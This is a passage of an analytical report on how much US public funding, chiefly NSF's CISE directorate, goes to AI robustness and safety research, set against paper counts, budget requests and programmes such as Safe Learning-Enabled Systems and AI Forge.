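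Even this is probably too narrow, because it rests on the assumption that a grant's size is unrelated to its topic and doesn't account for differences in how long grants last. NSF's figures for research grants also leave out equipment and cooperative agreements, whereas the federation's search covered all CISE awards and its capabilities category explicitly included computing clusters.

A single very large award can substantially change robustness's share of the money. Suppose one of the 300 grants is ten times the size of each of the others. The share would be 27/309, or 8.7 percent, if that grant were one of the 18 on robustness, and 18/309, or 5.8 percent, if it paid for a computing cluster. Whether the sample includes such an award is a matter of luck, and with about 60 AI grants a year, one could largely determine a year's result.

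### A flat total and a rising part

The results seem inconsistent. If robustness stayed at about 6 percent and interpretability and fairness at about 2 percent each, those three areas made up about 10 percent every year. Adding privacy should have raised the total from between 10 and 11 percent in 2018 to about 16 percent in 2022, or 15 percent by the figures in the summary. Those totals roughly match the reported range of 10 to 15 percent, but they would mean the total grew by about half, and the federation found no trend in it.

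The total could have stayed level only if the other areas had lost about five points between them, half of their combined share. That would be an important finding, because it would mean that privacy had grown at the expense of other trustworthy AI research, but the study reports no trend in robustness or fairness.

The most likely explanation is that the yearly samples were too small to give a clear answer. With 60 AI grants a year, a rise in the total from 10 to 16 percent means an increase from six grants to about ten. The difference between two such years has a standard error of about six percentage points, as large as the rise itself, even before weighting by money. This much noise could also have hidden moderate falls in the other areas.

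The same doubt applies to privacy, though less strongly. A share above 6 percent in 2022 corresponds to about four average grants, while the 0.1 percent in 2018 could have been a single small grant. If privacy grants were equally common in both years and the two samples together contained five of them, at least four would fall in 2022 about 18 percent of the time. The study's other years make chance a less likely explanation, because the share had already begun to grow around 2020. Privacy research probably did get a larger share by the end of the period, but the sixtyfold growth implied by the lowest and highest reported figures is less credible.

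### Six percent of what

The study sampled only CISE awards, so the 6 percent applies only to CISE's AI spending. NSF's figure for that spending in 2024 is $342.18 million, which gives about $20.5 million a year for robustness and safety. The interval of 4 to 9 percent gives roughly $14 million to $31 million.

The study's period ended before 2024, so this assumes that the share had not changed since. The same chapter in NSF's earlier budget requests gives CISE's AI spending for two of the years the study covered: $297 million in 2019 (request for 2021) and $344 million in 2021 (request for 2023).

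| Budget | AI spending ($ million) | Six percent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| CISE, 2019 | 297.0 | 17.8 |
| CISE, 2021 | 344.0 | 20.6 |
| CISE, 2024 plan | 342.2 | 20.5 |
| All of NSF, 2021 | 701.8 | 42.1 |
| All of NSF, 2024 plan | 635.7 | 38.1 |
| All of NSF, 2025 plan | 965.2 | 57.9 |

The last three rows show the result of applying the percentage to the wrong budget. Those figures would be right only if the rest of NSF spent the same share of its AI money on robustness as CISE did, and the study contains no evidence about that. The engineering, mathematics and physics directorates also fund AI, and much of the AI work they fund may be applications. If none of it concerned robustness, CISE's $20.5 million would be about 3 percent of NSF's AI spending in the 2024 plan.

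The federation also reports that NSF spends about $20 million a year on dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI, out of nearly $800 million for all its AI research. The 6 percent also comes to about $20 million, but the match is a coincidence. The dedicated programmes cover fairness as well as safety, while the 6 percent includes robustness grants from any CISE programme.

Even the AI budget for CISE alone depends on what NSF counts as AI. NSF's *Summary Tables*, from its budget request for 2020, puts CISE's spending on AI in 2018 at $133 million, in a table that lists robotics and cybersecurity separately. Six percent of that would be $8 million. One year of growth is unlikely to explain the jump to $297 million in 2019, so most of the difference probably comes from a different definition of AI.

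The larger figure suits the study better because the search terms covered vision, language and machine learning in general, and the sorted grants included applications of AI in other fields. But nobody has checked whether the grants the analysts counted as AI are the ones in NSF's total, and NSF notes that its AI spending may overlap with other topics. CISE probably spent between $10 million and $35 million a year on research whose main stated aim was robustness or safety, with a central estimate of $20 million.

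### Judging a grant by its abstract

A larger sample would not correct errors of judgement. The federation's analysts describe many of their decisions as subjective and call their estimates "neither exact nor conclusive". They saw only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed aims that appeared only in the full application. Abstracts also serve partly to promote a project, and applicants had some reason to use the language of trustworthy AI because NSF had begun to emphasise it in public statements.

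Small errors in sorting can change a small share considerably. Let t be the true share of robustness grants, s the fraction of them that a reader recognises, and f the fraction of other AI grants that the reader wrongly counts as robustness. The measured share is then

s × t + f × (1 − t).

If a reader recognises 80 percent of robustness grants and wrongly counts 2 percent of other grants as robustness grants, a measured share of 6 percent implies a true share of 5.1 percent. If the reader recognises only half of robustness grants and wrongly counts 1 percent of the others, the true share is 10.2 percent. A second person sorting the same abstracts independently would give some idea of how reliable the decisions were, but the study reports no such comparison.

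To limit the problem, the analysts sorted grants into specific research areas, because they expected people to agree more readily on those than on whether a project was "trustworthy". They also linked to a list of the sampled grants and their categories, so anyone who disagrees can sort them again.

The areas overlap, so more careful reading can't resolve some disagreements. In the CelebA test, a classifier that uses gender as a shortcut for hair colour does badly on one group of people. A project to correct this could count as robustness or as fairness. Interpretability research may aim to reveal shortcuts, and the analysts give the example of a project that makes systems both easier to interpret and more robust. Each grant has only one primary aim, so moving such a project between areas raises one share and lowers the other without changing the total for all four.

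The boundary with capabilities matters more, because moving a grant across it changes the total. For example, a grant to build a more accurate image classifier may also promise that the classifier will cope with bad weather. The analysts would have counted that grant under capabilities, with robustness as a secondary aim at most.

There is some evidence that this affects robustness more than the other areas. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* found that the terms "reliability", "safety" and "robustness" were spread widely across clusters of related AI research papers, while "interpretability", "explainability" and "privacy" were concentrated in fewer clusters. CSET suggests that researchers widely treat the first three as ordinary measures of a system's quality and may study the other three as separate subjects.

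If grants follow the same pattern, a count by primary aim will include most of the privacy research but miss much of the work that touches on robustness. The 6 percent would then be too low as an estimate of all such work, but not necessarily as an estimate of serious work. The study's rule was meant to leave out projects that touch on robustness without contributing much to it, such as one that reports its accuracy on a few noisy images.

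### The funders outside the count

CISE is only one source of public money for AI research. It accounted for 64 percent of NSF's AI spending in 2019, 49 percent in 2021 and 54 percent in the 2024 plan. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing, puts AI research spending across its member agencies at $2,914 million in 2022. CISE's AI spending in 2021 was about 12 percent of that.

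Agencies other than NSF make many of the grants. In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) counted 19,459 federal AI grants from January 2017 to May 2023. NSF awarded about 8,800 of them, the Navy 2,300 and the National Institutes of Health 2,000. They identified AI grants using a commercial database that automatically classifies grants by research field, so their numbers are not directly comparable with the federation's.

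The armed forces are the most important omission. AI accounted for 28 percent of the Navy's grants and about a quarter of those from the Army and Air Force, compared with 13 percent of NSF's. At DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, it was more than 30 percent. These agencies have reason to care about robustness, since their systems have to work in unfamiliar places and against opponents who try to deceive them. That doesn't show how much they spend on it, because they may also put most of their AI money into new capabilities and applications.

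Defence research is also harder to count this way. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that seven of the ten agencies that gave the highest share of their AI grants to companies belonged to the Department of Defense. Their count covers only competitive grants, but agencies can pay for technology in other ways, such as procurement. Reporting also varies greatly between agencies.

The overall figure depends mostly on funding that wasn't measured. Suppose CISE provides 12 percent of federal AI research money and spends 6 percent of its share on robustness. If the other agencies spend 3 percent of theirs on robustness, the federal figure is about 3.4 percent. If they spend 12 percent, it is about 11.3 percent. The 6 percent therefore can't represent the US government, and still less research by companies or other countries. The federation chose CISE to keep the study focused, and suggested that later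 studies examine NSF's other directorates and other agencies whose grants are public.

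## Other counts, later budgets and the argument over public spending

The 6 percent estimate covers one directorate of one agency and ends in 2022. Counts of published papers cover much more, including research funded by companies, charities and other governments. Their results range from 0.3 to 14 percent, mainly because their definitions of the subject differ.

### Counting papers by keyword, classifier and conference

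CSET took 13 keywords from NIST's framework, including "reliable", "safety", "robustness", "bias" and "trust". At least one of them appeared in the title or abstract of 322,209 English-language papers from 2010 to 2021, or 14 percent of the AI papers in CSET's collection.

An unknown number of those papers have nothing to do with making AI trustworthy, such as papers on using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets. CSET's analysts therefore also looked at clusters of papers that cite one another, and picked out those in which at least 25 percent of the papers contained a keyword. Only 18 qualified. Six were about adversarial attacks, and none was specifically about distribution shift. The word "robustness" appeared in AI papers from 8,758 clusters, compared with 958 for "fairness". Research on attacks seems to be a recognisable field, while work on accidental shift seems to be scattered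 across the rest of AI, which makes it much harder to count.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's data project, instead used a classifier trained on papers that CSET staff had labelled by hand as safety research or not. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 papers from 2018 to 2023 concerned AI safety, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. Safety research grew by 312 percent over the period, but the rest of AI research grew too.

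ETO's broad definition of safety includes adversarial inputs, distribution shift, explainability, biased models and alignment, though not most privacy research. The fall from 14 to 2 percent therefore probably comes mostly from the requirement that safety be a paper's main subject. The difference in dates can't explain it, because ETO's period is later and safety research was growing. ETO is also less likely to count a paper that relies on better benchmark scores to show its value, as many papers on training methods for distribution shift do. This rule may exclude a good deal of robustness research.

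The numbers are unstable even with a fixed definition. In the 2018–2023 figures, American organisations contributed to 30 percent of the 45,000 papers, or about 13,500. In ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, they contributed to 11,829. Moving the period forward a year should have raised the American count, since American output was 66 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019. A change in the underlying records or in the classifier probably explains the fall.

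A 2026 count covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model was used to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by title and abstract. Safety papers made up 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026, not including that year's NeurIPS.

The 2019 starting point is uncertain because it is only nine papers. If the language model misclassified one in every 500 other papers as safety papers, these errors would account for about five of the nine in 2019, but only about 22 of the 999 in 2026. The rise since 2023 is much more reliable.

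| Count | Years | What qualifies a paper | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2010–2021 | Any of 13 keywords | 14 |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | Safety, broadly defined, as the main subject | About 2 |
| Three conferences | 2019–2023 | Safety of advanced AI, including misalignment | 0.9 |
| Three conferences | 2026 | The same | 8.3 |

The conference count is a poor measure of robustness research as a whole. Adversarial robustness accounts for 298 of the 2,328 safety papers, or about 0.5 percent of all accepted papers, and red-teaming for another 286. General reliability belongs to a different class, with truthfulness and explainability. A paper on why a tumour detector fails at a new hospital would probably not count as safety research, so the rise to 8.3 percent is not evidence that research on distribution shift has grown.

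None of these counts measures spending. A theoretical paper may cost little more than a student's salary, while experiments on large models can use a lot of computing. If safety papers cost half as much as other papers on average, 2 percent of papers would correspond to about 1 percent of spending. Papers also appear years after the grants that paid for them.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF began a programme devoted to this subject in February 2023. It planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Each year it expected to make up to five awards of at most $800,000, lasting up to three years, and up to four of at most $1.5 million, lasting up to four years. The maximum number of awards at the maximum amounts would total $10 million a year.

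NSF's partners in the programme were two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to support it. If that was part of the planned $20 million, the public contribution was $15 million, or $7.5 million a year, about 2 percent of the AI spending in CISE's 2024 plan. If robustness already received a steady 6 percent and the programme paid only for additional work, the share for robustness would have risen to about 8 percent. The actual increase was probably smaller, because some of the same researchers might have won NSF grants through other programmes.

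The rules were unusually strict about what counted as safety. Applicants had to state the conditions under which their system would be safe, then test whether it was. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on ordinary measures such as accuracy. It also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, which limited the programme to accidental failures.

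NSF announced the first awards, which totaled $10.9 million for 11 projects. One, at Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, concerns power systems under distribution shift. Another, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, develops algorithms that detect out-of-distribution data. A third, at the University of Virginia, searches for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then uses them to improve the software. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF now lists the call as archived.

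### Cancelled grants and disputed budgets

In 2025 NSF had to halt grants that conflicted with President Trump's executive orders, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). The targets NSF named included diversity programmes and research on misinformation, but not robustness. Research on fairness in AI was probably at greater risk of being halted. There seems to be no published count of how many robustness grants NSF cancelled.

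NSF also made 21 percent fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, 8,377 in all, according to AIMBE (2026), an association of medical and biological engineers. Unless robustness's share of these grants rose, fewer new robustness projects would have started.

The White House then asked Congress to cut NSF's budget for 2026 to $3.9 billion, less than half its previous level. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, 3 percent less than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

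The request for 2027 was almost as low, at $3.96 billion, plus $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, puts the House bill at $7 billion, a 20 percent cut from 2026, in its *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved that bill 32 to 28 on May 13, 2026, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The Senate committee was then still drafting its own version.

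Both requests set aside $655.23 million for AI, 3 percent more than the 2024 plan. But NSF had planned $965.2 million for 2025, so the 2027 request is about a third lower than the 2025 plan.

The request for 2026 also moved money between directorates, as NSF's breakdown shows:

| Part of NSF | AI spending, 2024 plan ($ million) | AI spending, 2026 request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing (CISE) | 342.18 | 284.54 |
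| Engineering | 77.80 | 83.19 |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 73.07 | 90.07 |
| Biology | 20.00 | 50.00 |
| Geosciences | 1.95 | 24.20 |
| All of NSF | 635.65 | 655.23 |

Under the request, CISE's AI spending would have fallen by 17 percent while biology's more than doubled. If robustness had stayed at 6 percent of CISE's AI spending, it would have dropped from $20.5 million to about $17 million, even though NSF's AI total went up. The extra AI money in biology may go to using AI rather than studying why it fails. Congress gave NSF far more than the request, so the agency did not have to make the cut to CISE.

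In the 2026 request, NSF lists the "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" among many subjects it would support, but gives no amount. Nobody appears to have repeated the federation's count for later years or published a newer estimate of robustness's share of public AI funding.

### AI Forge

The largest change in direction came in June 2026, when DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, which funds university research on AI for national security. The programme concentrates on interpretability, adversarial robustness and control (techniques that keep a system within the limits its operators set). Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose these priorities at a workshop in January 2026.

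The first research agenda lists 15 challenges, five of them on adversarial robustness. DARPA asks for models that withstand poisoned training data, defences against attackers who adapt, and groups of AI agents that can still cooperate when an adversary controls some of them. It also wants ways to secure models that keep learning after deployment, and more credible tests. Some of the challenges also involve accidental shift. For example, a model that keeps learning has to distinguish harmless changes in its data from an attack. The control challenges include goal misgeneralisation, the problem in the CoinRun experiment.

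Public priorities have therefore partly reversed. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded defence against adversaries, but AI Forge devotes a branch to it and leaves most accidental failures to its other branches.

AI Forge capped first-cycle budgets at $1.5 million for 12 months, not counting cloud computing, while the largest grants under the earlier programme provided the same amount over as many as four years. A short, well-funded project suits questions that a team can settle quickly by experiment, but not studies that follow a deployed model through several years of drift.

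Universities showed strong interest, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its initial request for information. In August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, and DARPA does not appear to have announced any first-cycle awards since. Nine challenges are planned for the second cycle. AI Forge has also added a fourth branch, assurance, which covers how to verify results that exceed human expertise and how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. This branch brings the programme closer to the problem of distribution shift.

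The programme's total budget is unclear. *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade, mentions projects of about $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. About 14 awards a year at the first-cycle cap would match the $20 million that CISE probably spends on robustness, but only some of them would be for robustness.

A new count like the federation's would probably miss this money. The federation searched for awards by CISE, but NSF's part in AI Forge comes under its technology directorate. Universities receive their funds through subcontracts with Riverside Research, the nonprofit that runs the selection, so the individual projects may not appear in NSF's award database.

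### British and European programmes

Other governments fund similar research, mostly under broader headings. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, began a £33 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems in 2020. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aims to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Britain's AI Security Institute offered £8.5 million in grants that year for research on protecting society from AI risks. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, including money from foreign partners and companies.

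In the European Union, a research network on trustworthy AI called TAILOR received about €12 million starting in 2020. France put about €45 million into Confiance.ai, a programme that began in 2021 and worked on trustworthy AI for critical industrial products.

These amounts can't be turned into a share comparable with 6 percent, because they cover several years and subjects, and nobody seems to have sorted either government's AI grants by aim. The Alignment Project, for example, is mainly about whether systems pursue the goals people intend, which robustness research addresses only in part.

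### A new official name for AI

A change in official terminology also complicates future counts of American grants. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the order applies to official documents and communications. NSF is updating its communications to match and has already renamed its AI page *Super Intelligence*, but the page's "funding in SI" link still searches for "artificial intelligence".

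The federation's search terms included "artificial intelligence" and "AI". If grant abstracts adopt the new wording, the same search will find fewer awards, and the shares could change too. Suppose 36 of 600 AI awards, or 6 percent, are for robustness. Most abstracts would still match another term, such as "machine learning", but if the search missed 10 percent of the robustness awards and 30 percent of the others, robustness's measured share would rise to 7.6 percent without any change in spending.

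Adding the new term to the search would mostly solve the problem. But its abbreviation, "SI", would also match references to the international system of units and, if the search ignores capital letters, the chemical symbol for silicon.

### Why companies might spend too little

The usual case for public money is that companies will not pay for enough of this research. Suppose a new method for detecting unfamiliar inputs would cost a company $1 million to develop, save that company $600,000 and save everyone else $5 million. The research would be worth doing, but the company would lose $400,000 on it. A company that does develop such a method also has a reason to keep it secret, because competitors could copy it for free.

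DARPA makes a version of this argument for defence, describing the problems in its agenda as "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them brings companies no immediate profit. The reasoning is plausible, particularly for weapons and intelligence systems, which have few civilian customers. But DARPA was arguing for its own programme, and it gives no figures for what companies spend.

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They point out that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, while companies put vast resources into making systems more powerful.

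A third of CISE's AI spending in the 2024 plan would be $114 million a year. The proposal covers interpretability, human oversight of AI, tests for dangerous abilities and other subjects as well as robustness, so this figure should not be compared with the $20 million for robustness alone. The federation's total of 10 to 15 percent for robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy is a closer but still rough comparison. By that measure, CISE would have to double or triple its share to reach a third.

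The figure of a third is based on a judgement about priorities, not a calculation of costs and benefits. Someone could accept that funders neglect safety and still think the right share was a fifth or a half. A subject that accounts for only 2 percent of publications could deserve more money than it gets, or less, depending on what additional research would achieve.

### What companies already have reason to do

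Companies lose money when their products fail, and customers who can compare products will pay for reliable ones. Waymo had to restrict its service in bad weather and recall its whole fleet, and Epic replaced a sepsis model that outsiders had criticised. CLIP, a model that produced one of the biggest known gains in robustness to natural shift, came from a company with commercial reasons to build better models. If companies would have done the research anyway, a public grant for it does little more than save them money.

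However, these incentives work best for failures that customers notice and can trace to the product, such as a car stranded in floodwater. Hospitals often can't do either when a model misses a case of sepsis. Epic had little reason to pay for the independent test that exposed its first sepsis model's weakness, let alone publish the results.

Companies also have weak incentives to prevent failures when the harm could exceed what they can pay. If a failure could cost society $100 billion and would bankrupt a company worth $10 billion, the owners lose at most $10 billion, so preventing it is worth at most a tenth as much to them as to society. Liability rules or compulsory insurance could correct part of this, so research grants are not the only possible response.

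The argument about incentives is therefore a good reason not to give a taxi company a grant to fix its flood detection, but a much weaker reason not to fund independent tests, shared data from many hospitals, or theory that any developer can use.

### Robustness that comes with general progress

Some measures of safety improve as models become more capable, even if nobody works on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on standard ability tests into one capability score, then measured how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, so researchers could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. This practice is the "safetywashing" of the title.

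Robustness to natural shift often improves as models get better in general. Models' accuracy on the original ImageNet test predicted nearly all the variation in their scores on the rebuilt version. A grant that raised the new score only by making a classifier better in general would add little to what other AI research was already doing. Reserving a third of the budget for safety could make this problem worse, because applicants would have more reason to describe general research as safety research.

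Some weaknesses barely respond to general progress, so the finding doesn't show that such progress will be enough to make systems robust. Ordinary training leaves even very accurate networks open to attack, and the tumour detectors' accuracy at familiar hospitals was a poor guide to their accuracy at a new one. In such cases, a funder can learn almost nothing from higher scores on the usual tests about whether the problem is getting smaller.

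A large gap can also remain between a model's accuracy on shifted data and its ordinary accuracy, even when the two are closely correlated. If accuracy on shifted data always stays 11 points lower, every system that people use in the meantime still has the problem. Many of those systems will never be large. For example, a leaf-disease classifier that has to run on a cheap phone can't simply copy the methods of a model trained on hundreds of millions of images.

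*Safetywashing* mostly implies a rule for choosing projects. Funders can ask whether a method improves robustness by more than its effect on ordinary performance would predict, which is what effective robustness measures. NSF had set a similar condition for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems a year earlier, when it excluded safety gained as a by-product of accuracy.

### Whether more money would buy more robustness

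Doubling the budget for research of the same kind might not have doubled the progress. None of the alternatives in the DomainBed comparison clearly beat ordinary training, and progress against attacks on CIFAR-10 slowed after 2021 despite far more data and computing power.

But the DomainBed comparison was itself robustness research, and it probably saved other teams from building on methods that don't work. Some of the most useful remedies were also easy to apply, such as adding one slide from a new hospital to the training data or retraining only a network's last layer. Both depended on somebody having collected and labelled the right data. Companies that treat their data as an asset have little reason to share it, and academic researchers get more credit for a new method than for collecting another hospital's slides. Collecting and labelling such data therefore seems to be where extra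 public money is most likely to pay for something that nobody else would.
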